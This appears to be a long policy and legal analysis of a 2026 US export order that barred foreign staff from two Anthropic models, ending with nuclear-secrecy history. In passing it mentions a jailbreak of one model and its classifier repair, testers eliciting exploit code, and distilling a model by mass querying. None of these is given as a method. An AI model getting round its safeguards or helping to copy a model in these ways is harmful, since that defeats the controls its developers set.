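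BIS's actions in November are better evidence. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in other countries on chips they could not legally buy. To stop this, BIS now requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS attached this requirement to the chips and did not declare that remote use is an export. The Wiley lawyers conclude that the new rule considerably narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it. The rule deals with chips and the companies that rent them, so it does not decide whether an employee in San Francisco may type a question into Claude.

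### When an answer is itself controlled technology

Even if using a model is not an export, a particular answer might be. The EAR define technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item, and Rozenshtein notes that these items can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. Suppose a foreign employee asks a model to attack a program and it produces working exploit code, which uses a flaw in the program to break in. If an entry on the control list covers that code or the explanation that comes with it, the employee receives controlled technology by reading the answer, which is clearly a release because the information is on the screen.

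Most answers raise no such problem, because an explanation that the model has pieced together from textbooks is published information, which the EAR do not control. Anthropic's claim that the June jailbreak revealed only vulnerabilities that were already known therefore matters legally. If they had been published, a list of them was probably not controlled. A new flaw with a working exploit would be much more likely to be controlled.

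The problem is worst in tests of dangerous abilities before a model's release. The model should refuse customers who ask for an exploit or a weapon design, but testers try to get the dangerous answer and are the first people to see it. A foreign tester who succeeds may have received controlled technology. Since the employer cannot know the result in advance, it would have to apply for a licence that covers the tester for a whole category of technology, or give the test only to US persons.

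However, the argument has a serious gap as a defence of the June order. Lutnick required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers that do not yet exist are at most potential access. If the department had relied on the content of answers, the natural remedy would have been a rule for staff who run cyber and weapons tests, since an employee who uses the model to fix billing software is very unlikely to receive anything on the control list.

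The government could reply that it had to ban all use because Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks it would need a preventive argument like this to justify a ban on all foreign access. The argument should be stronger for employees than for the public, since employees can use versions with fewer safeguards. But if the government included employees because they could get unfiltered answers, it is hard to explain why the June 26 exemption restored foreign employees' access only to the less restricted model.

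### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Even if there was an export, the department needed a legal power to require a licence for it. Lutnick cited 15 CFR 744.22(b), the provision on military intelligence, and 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The military-intelligence provision fits his action poorly because it concerns particular countries, and he applied it to every foreign person. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives the fear of such uses some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this provision to restrict everyone regardless of country.

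The department would say that it was guarding against diversion, in which an item goes to one person and ends up with another. A Chinese intelligence service could use a Canadian customer as a front, so a licence requirement limited to Chinese customers would be easy to avoid. This argument is reasonable for anonymous customers on the internet but much less convincing for a Canadian researcher at Anthropic, because the company knows who its employees are and can supervise their work. The department would have to maintain that the researcher posed an unacceptable risk and that a colleague with US citizenship did not. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the whole foreign staff for Mythos 5, which suggests that officials had no particular reason to think any of them dangerous.

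Section 4817(b)(1) suits a worldwide requirement better because it does not depend on a link to military intelligence. It allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and a model with unusual skill at cyberattacks is a plausible example. But the section only covers exports of technology, so the department would still have to show that the employee had received the technology. It could show this for an engineer who has the weights, but it would have the same difficulty as before with an employee who only reads the model's answers.

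Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to use the department's powers. Once officials identify the technical features that make a model dangerous, BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know the threshold. BIS could also say explicitly whether the control exempts employees, as it did for weights in 2025.

### Copying a model through its answers

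The best reply to this is that someone can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In distillation, a group sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. If a competitor can use enough answers to build something close to the original, a rule that protects only the weights leaves a large gap. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will argue that access to a frontier model is therefore equivalent to a release.

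Officials may have had this in mind in June. According to a single-source account noted in Hoefer (2026), *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, their suspicion about a group linked to China included a fear that an adversary could distil Mythos. Hoefer also gives the general case for acting early, which is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread and may act too late if it waits for proof that a model adds something new.

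This is a serious policy argument, but the text of the rules is against it. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that there is no reason to treat the possibility of distillation differently, since it is also a matter of potential access. A fair response is that distillation may be far more practical than reconstructing source code, and that the people who wrote the exclusion were not thinking of AI. A court might accept this as a reason for Congress to change the law but still decline to change it itself.

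The argument is even weaker for employees, because distillation takes an enormous number of questions. An employer can track each employee's use of an internal model and could limit it. A foreign employee who asked for a few hundred answers a day would not be copying the model, but the June order still applied to that employee.

Officials could also point to the Treasury Department, whose sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has wider language about transactions. That Act also bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. According to the essay, the Commerce Department probably cannot apply the Treasury's broad reading to a statute about exports.

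### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One lawsuit might have tested these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued Lutnick and other defendants in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. Legion had been using Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It told the court that it had lost its main development tool instantly and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). While the case was pending, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

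Legion asked the court to set the order aside and block its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which the government may not restrict under the emergency powers statute. The second argument had an obvious problem, because Lutnick had relied on export law, which has no such limit.

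Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether a federal agency "can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The court did not rule on that question or on the department's reading.

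A judgment for Legion would have settled only part of the question for AI companies' own staff. Legion's Canadian developers worked in Canada and used the model as customers, so the dispute was about ordinary exports over the internet. A ruling that remote use is not an export would have helped an Anthropic salesperson on a visa, but not a foreign engineer with access to the weights. No employee in the engineer's position is known to have sued.

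### Which staff a court would probably find covered

A court would most readily find a release if a foreign engineer copied or opened the weights of Mythos 5. It would find one almost as readily if the engineer read the model's source code, because the deemed-export rule names source code. However, Lutnick's letter named two models but not their code, so Anthropic could argue that the order didn't cover code it also used for its older models.

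A foreign tester who obtains a new, working exploit has probably received controlled technology if the exploit matches an entry on the control list. A court could accept that and still refuse to let the department bar the tester from every other use of the model. Employees who use the model as customers do, to write memos or correct ordinary code, are the least likely to be covered. The advisory opinions and the exclusion of object code are both reasons not to cover them, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

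Even for the engineer with the weights, the department would have to defend both its finding of a release and the licence requirement. Its case would be strongest if the engineer were a citizen of China, one of the countries named in the military-intelligence provision. If the engineer were Canadian, the department would need evidence that the weights could reach a foreign intelligence service through that engineer, or it would have to win on section 4817 alone.

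## What a nationality limit stops in safety and engineering teams

The amount of work a nationality limit stops depends on how many of the people doing that work are foreign persons. AI companies do not publish this number, so the available figures count people by where they were born or educated.

### Who does the work

The closest figure for leading AI researchers in the United States is still the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's July 2023 estimate of about 70 percent. According to Just Security, the research group MacroPolo studied the authors of papers at top AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024. It found that 38 percent of them had earned their first degree in China, compared with 29 percent five years before. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites an estimate that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers have a first degree from outside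 the United States, though this appears to count researchers wherever they work. Kraus also reports that roughly 70 percent of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad.

None of these figures shows how many people are foreign persons. If 70 percent of a lab's researchers were born abroad, half of that group might be on visas, or only a tenth. Confusing foreign birth with foreign-person status produced a false story in June 2026. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, one of Anthropic's best-known researchers, could not use the company's models because he was not American, and International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* put the claim in its headline. Karpathy has a green card, as the article goes on to report, so the order did not apply to him.

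Recent arrivals are the most likely to be foreign persons. Kraus notes that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. A new graduate on a visa has had less time to get a green card than a senior colleague, and Indian and Chinese nationals can wait years because the United States limits how many green cards it issues annually to people from any one country. Lutnick's order therefore probably affected junior staff more than senior staff, and affected Indian and Chinese staff disproportionately.

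Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public does not include a count of how many of its employees this describes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

### What access each task needs

Limits on access to the weights and code, on testing unreleased models, and on ordinary use would each stop different work. The table lists the access each task needs and what a foreign person could still do after losing it.

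| Task | Access it needs | What a barred employee could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Training code and saved copies of the weights | Train models outside the limit |
| Code review | Source code | Review code that the restricted model does not use |
| On-call repair | Live systems, source code and sometimes the weights | Take shifts for other services |
| Interpretability research | Weights and the signals inside the running model | Study older or publicly available models |
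| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Answers from a version with few safeguards | Write test questions, but not read the answers |
| Fixing jailbreaks | The affected model and its safeguards | Prepare examples with other models |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Users' requests and the model's answers | Watch other models |
| Writing code with the restricted model | Prompts and answers | Use an older model |

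A training run produces a model's weights, often over several weeks and on thousands of chips. Engineers watch it for faults and decide when to go back to a saved copy. If the company removes one of them halfway through, the run continues, but the others may not know why that person chose a particular setting, and a wrong guess can waste days of computing. The June order named two finished models, so it did not directly affect training. Officials had earlier considered a ban on foreign staff at every lab, which might have directly affected it.

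A nationality limit leaves fewer engineers to review code changes before the company adopts them, so changes wait longer or someone less knowledgeable approves them. The company also has trouble deciding which code the limit covers, because successive models share much of their code. An engineer barred from code they wrote last month still remembers it, so the limit protects only what colleagues add later.

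On-call engineers take turns being available day and night and may have to repair a failing service within minutes. A substitute who has never worked on that service can follow written instructions for known faults, but will probably take longer to fix an unfamiliar one.

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internals to try to work out how it produces its answers. They can practise on an older model or one with public weights, but their findings may not hold for the model the company is about to release. If the only person studying a suspicious behaviour loses access to the weights, the company may have to delay the model or release it with the behaviour unexplained.

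Testing for dangerous capabilities takes people who know biology or hacking well enough to press the model for dangerous answers and judge what it produces. If a nationality limit excludes the best tester, the test may still finish on time but make the model look safer than it is, possibly without anyone noticing. Just Security accepts that ITAR may require a lab to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons tests, but would let them keep using the model for other work.

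A shortage of people affects monitoring more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and about five allowing for holidays. If the company loses two of the five, nobody is watching for part of the week unless the others work overtime.

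A narrow limit spares most of a company's staff but does less to protect the work of those who study a model's dangers. A control on weights alone would let a foreign salesperson keep using the product but would stop a foreign interpretability researcher's work. A control on dangerous answers alone would mainly stop foreign testers.

Engineers in all these jobs may also use the restricted model to write software. Under the June order, foreign staff could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, so they lost only whatever the two newer models did better. No one, including Anthropic, seems to have published a measurement of how much this slowed them down.

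Removing a foreign employee's login is simple, but the model may also be running inside other tools. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, a deemed export can also arise when a coding environment, an automated agent or an internal tool sends a foreign employee's request to the restricted model. Some tools adopt the latest model automatically, so the employee may not know they are using it. If Mythos 5 checks every change to a team's code and posts comments for the whole team to read, the company has to move the checker to an older model for everyone or split the code between two places to keep those comments from foreign members. It is doubtful whether reading such a comment is legally a release, but a company that faces criminal penalties is unlikely to take the risk.

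### An illustration with a team of ten

In a hypothetical team, ten engineers maintain the safeguards of one model, and four of them are foreign persons. Barring the four removes 40 percent of the team. Each change needs one engineer to write it and another to review it. Ten people can form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 different pairs, and six people can form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15, so the bar removes two thirds of the possible pairs. This is more than 40 percent because a pair is lost if either member is barred.

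If a nationality limit leaves a team with six of its ten engineers, they can still review one another's changes and might do about 60 percent of the earlier work. But each engineer can ask only five colleagues for a review, down from nine. If each is on call for a week at a time, their turn comes every six weeks instead of every ten.

The result is much worse if one of the four barred engineers is the only specialist. Suppose only one engineer understands the filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and every change to the filter needs this engineer as writer or reviewer. Before the bar, nine pairs could change the filter. Afterwards none can, although the six remaining engineers still form 15 pairs for other work. If the specialist were instead a green card holder among those six, five pairs could still change the filter.

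A manager who does not know anybody's immigration status would put the chance of losing the specialist at four in ten. With a second specialist, the chance that the bar removes both is 6 in 45, or about 13 percent. There is still a two-thirds chance that it removes at least one, and the two could then no longer check each other's work. If the order takes effect the same evening, the company has no time to train a replacement.

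### Repairing the flaw

Rozenshtein warned that a control might shut out the researchers needed to fix the flaw. A restriction that covers foreign staff from the first day removes part of the team just when the government wants the work done, so the flaw may last longer.

The June repair is the only direct test so far, and the nationality limit did not prevent it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers and blocks them. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique found by Amazon's researchers in over 99 percent of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company finished the work within 18 days, during which the controls required its foreign staff to have a licence to use Fable 5, the model it was repairing.

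Anthropic has not said who did the work, so it is impossible to tell whether the absence of foreign staff slowed it. Several things made it easier to work without them. The classifier is a separate system, and Lutnick's letter did not name it. Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a barred engineer could probably have used it to prepare examples and left the final tests on Fable 5 to colleagues. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving people from other teams, so it may have had more people to spare than usual. But foreign staff could do much less without access to the newest model if a flaw appeared only in that model or if repairing it meant changing the weights.

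Another reason the limit did little damage is that Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for its customers. A slow repair would have prolonged the outage, but no attacker could have used the jailbreak in the meantime. Rozenshtein's argument applies more strongly to an order that bars only foreign staff and leaves the product on sale, because customers, some of whom might be attackers, would have the flawed model until it was repaired.

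Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, expected similar trouble at companies that use such models to find flaws in their own software. A blunt restriction can slow their repairs and "push workarounds into less transparent channels", she told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Most obviously, a barred engineer could ask a colleague to run a prompt and pass on the answer. The company's logs would then list the colleague as the requester, which would hamper any later investigation.

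### Fewer routes for theft

The main argument for a nationality limit is that a foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or hack anyone with access, so giving fewer people access leaves fewer routes for theft. If each member of the team of ten has the same small chance of becoming the source of a leak, removing four cuts the total risk by about 40 percent. But removing any four would have the same effect, so choosing them by nationality makes sense only if foreign persons are a greater risk than their colleagues.

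Kraus, who favours more immigration of AI researchers, accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets for the Chinese Communist Party. Kraus recommends that companies tighten their security and vet applicants, and adds that China can gain only so much by copying American methods because it is already close behind. This last argument is weaker for a model with an unusual new ability, such as Mythos 5's skill at cyberattacks. Concern about pressure from Beijing also doesn't explain a limit that covers Canadians.

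According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the entity was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any such threat. Barring a foreign researcher in San Francisco from the model would not have prevented the company's access. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, pointed out that it did not stop a US person from using the model and forwarding the answers to a foreign national.

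The theft argument is most convincing for the weights, but few employees need to be able to copy them. If the team of ten lets only two people move the weights, it closes 80 percent of the routes for stealing them through an employee, compared with 40 percent if it excludes the four foreign persons. All ten can also continue the rest of their work.

Dean Ball speculated in Fortune that people who fear AI threatens humanity's existence, perhaps including safety-minded employees at Anthropic, might welcome the June order because it could slow AI development. But a nationality limit is poorly suited to that aim because it removes safety researchers as well as other staff. The order also left Anthropic's staff free to train the next model, as long as they didn't need access to the two models it named.

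### Overseas offices and the UK AI Security Institute

A limit like the June order bars everyone in an overseas office, including US citizens. DW reported that The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop Anthropic's employees in countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models. The illustrative team would lose all its members in London. Overseas staff can also cover nights for California, since 9 a.m. in London is 1 a.m. in San Francisco. Without the London office, someone in California would have to work overnight.

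External testers abroad are in the same position. The most important is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It then tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June.

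The institute almost certainly lost access to both models on June 12, though no official appears to have said so outright. The letter required a licence for any transfer to the United Kingdom, and Anthropic suspended the models for all users. On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that they were "unavailable worldwide", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The prime minister's office lobbied Washington for an exemption, but a source quoted by the Telegraph said Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

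Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, approved only US institutions. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government how to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners. The institute was testing the model again by the last week of July, according to Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Unless Anthropic made an undisclosed exception, the institute was without Mythos 5 for at least 18 days and at most about seven weeks.

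The British institute had already finished its tests before the launch, so it mainly missed the repair of the safeguards. Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards, and did not mention a British test of the new ones. The institute might have had useful findings to contribute, since a member said in the same Lords debate that it had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not respond to the claim about its findings.

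Losing outside testers may matter more with each new model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside testers will need more access to help developers find problems such as jailbreaks.

Foreign testers can also lose access without an export order. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had no access to that version either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic gave no public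 reason. The June controls had ended two months earlier, so they did not require the decision, but they may have made the company more cautious about foreign testers.

The exclusion did not last. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the time it lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

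### Recruitment and departures since June 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of researchers who left an American lab, or refused a job at one, because of the order. Commentators have made predictions instead, as Gary Marcus did about Chinese-born researchers. Rozenshtein thought that a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American labs to hire the foreign talent they need, and Just Security warned that a policy of exclusion would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors. These predictions are reasonable for a permanent rule, but the order lasted 18 days, and a researcher with a good job and a pending green card application had strong reasons to wait.

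*Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing named immigration policy as a risk to its recruitment. The company also warned that its public statements on AI policy could expose employees to visa measures, EconoTimes reported, but it did not identify any that had already occurred. Companies list in these filings whatever might harm them, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the danger seriously but gives little evidence of whether it has lost anyone.

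Surveys from before the order concern immigration policy in general. In a 2021 survey that Kraus cites, 69 percent of AI researchers based in the United States said that visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to high-quality research. In a later survey, 18 percent of international students who planned to take a doctorate and stay in the United States said they would definitely not have chosen to study there under a proposed four-year cap on student visas, and another 31 percent said they probably would not have. People do not always act as they say they would in surveys. Some observers expected a large fall in international student enrolment in 2025, but Kraus reports that early government data suggested a milder effect.

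The order may also have made Anthropic more attractive to some candidates. Semafor observed that most of the company's earlier fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. But foreign employees did not lose access to their work in those fights, so a candidate on a visa might see this one differently.

Britain hopes to attract researchers who are worried about events in the United States. Asked in the Lords how it would do so, the minister pointed to its Global Talent Taskforce, help with visas and access to computing power, but did not say how many people had come. A proper measurement of the limit's effect would compare resignations and refused job offers among visa holders with those among green card holders at the same companies, before and after June 12. Both groups face the same politics, but only the visa holders lost access to the models.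 The companies have the records needed for this comparison but have not released them.

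## Nuclear research: clearances and the exclusion of foreign scientists

The United States has restricted who may work on nuclear weapons since 1942, so nuclear research has a much longer record than the 18 days of the June 2026 order. Officials have investigated individual workers, divided information among them and excluded whole nationalities, sometimes all at once.

### Foreign scientists on the Manhattan Project

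The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran it from September 1942 and depended heavily on scientists from enemy countries. Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen, led the team that started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago that December. The government had still classed him as an enemy alien two months earlier. Hans Bethe, a German who had become a US citizen in 1941, headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Senator Martin Heinrich argued that the Department of Energy, which inherited the project's laboratories, would not exist without Fermi and Bethe.

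Security officers had nearly kept some of these people out. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against giving secret work to Fermi or Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Groves distrusted Szilard so much that in October 1942 he tried to have him interned, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused. More than twenty years later, Groves still remembered his troubles with Szilard in *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

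Groves had the authority to overrule his security officers, and he used it. He later testified that he read the files himself because the officers would often not know what mattered in them. The Army was worried about the communist friends and relatives of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, but in July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for him on the ground that he was essential to the project.

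Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which merged its bomb research with the American effort. Groves accepted the British government's assurance that it had investigated them. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, was a Polish citizen who received permission to go even though he had declined to become a British citizen.

Under the export rules of 2026, Fermi would probably have counted as a US person because he had entered the country as an immigrant. Every member of the British mission would have been a foreign person.

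### Dividing the information

A clearance admitted a scientist to the project but not to all of its secrets. Employees learned only what they needed for their own task. Groves called this compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people work harder at their own jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity about everyone else's.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workforce could do their jobs without knowing what the work was for. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, mainly to build and run factories. An operator at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could keep the needle on a dial within its limits without knowing that the machine separated uranium.

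Researchers had a harder time working under compartmentalisation. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months, because separate groups each held part of an answer and nobody could put the parts together. No one can check that figure, and Szilard had quarrelled with Groves throughout the war. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks, complaining to Oppenheimer that the security policy meant doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

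The physicist Richard Feynman gave the most specific account of how secrecy slowed the work. The Army had sent technically trained young recruits to Los Alamos to run calculating machines but had not told them what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, and the group solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman said the recruits began working at night and inventing better methods. The explanation does not account for the whole increase, because Feynman had also just taken over the group and it had started to run several problems at once.

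Compartmentalisation also created a physical danger at Oak Ridge. Workers there stored uranium in solution without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The senior staff knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons and so makes a much smaller amount dangerous. After a visiting physicist noticed the problem, Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the danger arose, and the Army agreed.

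Oppenheimer had already won an exception for Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss the whole problem at a weekly colloquium. The laboratory needed this openness to solve problems that crossed several specialities, but it also meant that a spy in the right division could learn almost everything about the bomb's design.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war Congress put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of nuclear research and wrote the restrictions on information into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the uranium or plutonium for them, and on using these materials to generate power, unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

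Ordinary government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data was classified without any such decision, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home had in principle produced a secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A person who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

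Before anyone could see Restricted Data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate the person's character, associations and loyalty. The commission then had to determine that access would "not endanger the common defense or security". It called this permission a Q clearance, a name the Department of Energy still uses.

In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his clearance. Groves, who had cleared him in 1943, testified that he would not do so under the Atomic Energy Act. He read the Act as requiring officials to refuse anyone who might reasonably be a danger, even if they put the chance at only 5 or 10 percent, and as barring them from weighing the person's past service or usefulness against that danger. He had weighed those factors when he made clearance decisions during the war. The commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance,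 and the Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

Groves's reading was stricter than it had to be, but anyone designing a vetting scheme must decide whether officials may weigh a person's value to the work against the risk. If officials may consider only the risk, they will turn away some of the people the work most needs, because investigators have more to find when someone has had a long career and has many contacts.

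### How Britain built its own bomb

The Act also stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to keep collaborating fully after the war, but few members of Congress knew of the agreement when they voted. While Congress was debating the bill, it became public that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

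In January 1947 a small committee under the prime minister, Clement Attlee, secretly decided to build a British bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design team, and he and other veterans of the British mission there reconstructed from memory much of what they had learned. Britain exploded its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, using the same basic design as the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

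The exclusion probably delayed Britain's bomb but did not prevent it. Penney's team took almost six years, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project. Postwar Britain was also short of money and skilled staff, so nobody can say how much of the difference the Act caused. The United States, for its part, lost the help of people who had contributed to its own bomb.

The two governments allowed a limited exchange in 1948 and negotiated over a fuller one in 1949. Those talks collapsed after February 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, for espionage. Cooperation resumed only after the autumn of 1957, when Britain tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Congress amended the law in July 1958 to allow weapons information to be shared with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in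 developing atomic weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that month and still exchange weapons information under it.

Britain gained access to American designs under the 1958 condition because it had shown it could manage without them. By then American officials had few secrets left to keep from the British themselves, and they had more to gain from British research.

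### Two spies and a missile designer

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. The German consulate in Bristol told the British police in 1934 that he was a communist, but security officers gave the report little weight because it came from Nazi officials, and they later cleared him for bomb research. He started passing information to the Soviet Union in 1941 and became a British citizen in 1942. In 1944 he joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

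A limit on foreign persons would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, along with Penney, Rotblat and the rest of the British mission. Fuchs was cleared because officials discounted evidence they already had, and a more careful investigation might have stopped him without excluding anyone else. The exclusion of 1946 had the unintended benefit of keeping Fuchs, then working at Britain's nuclear laboratory, away from most new American research for the roughly three years before anyone suspected him.

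Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18 and offered the bomb's secrets to Soviet agents in October 1944. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on the weapon. A nationality limit would not have excluded Hall, who was born in New York, and there was little in a teenager's past for investigators to find. If the Army had barred the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union would still have had Hall's account of the plutonium bomb, though it was less complete than Fuchs's.

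Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs came with the British mission, and the other three, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were born in New York. A limit on foreigners would therefore have missed three of the four. Foreigners may still have been riskier than citizens, since one spy among some two dozen British scientists is a much higher rate than three among the thousands of Americans who worked there. But a single case is not enough to estimate a rate, and Fuchs was a risk because he was a communist, which investigators could have found out.

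American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall several years later by deciphering Soviet messages, after both kinds of limit had failed to catch them. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because they would have had to reveal the codebreaking in court.

Qian Xuesen is the usual example of the opposite mistake. He came to the United States from China to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and worked on classified rocket research during the war while still a Chinese citizen. He applied for US citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the government withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, immigration officers detained him for about two weeks, and the government kept him in the country for five more years so that his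 knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, around the time China released captured American airmen. Qian later led China's missile programme, which launched a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called the treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The case shows that a person who loses access keeps their knowledge and may take it to a rival. However, Qian might have left even if he had kept his clearance, since he had family in China, and China might have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied it with missiles and advisers in the late 1950s. His nationality was also not the only issue, because the government had cleared him as a Chinese citizen and later revoked his clearance over his alleged politics.

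Senator Bill Cassidy apparently had Qian in mind at the 2025 hearing. He asked whether officials could distinguish a scientist who was a security risk from one who would leave only because the government had cut off opportunities. Geraldine Richmond, a former under secretary at the Department of Energy, described the foreign ties that scientists have to disclose, but offered no way to tell the two apart.

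### Who is barred from the weapons laboratories now

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons and belong to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration. Most of the others do civilian research, and many have user facilities, which are large instruments, such as X-ray sources, that outside scientists can book for experiments.

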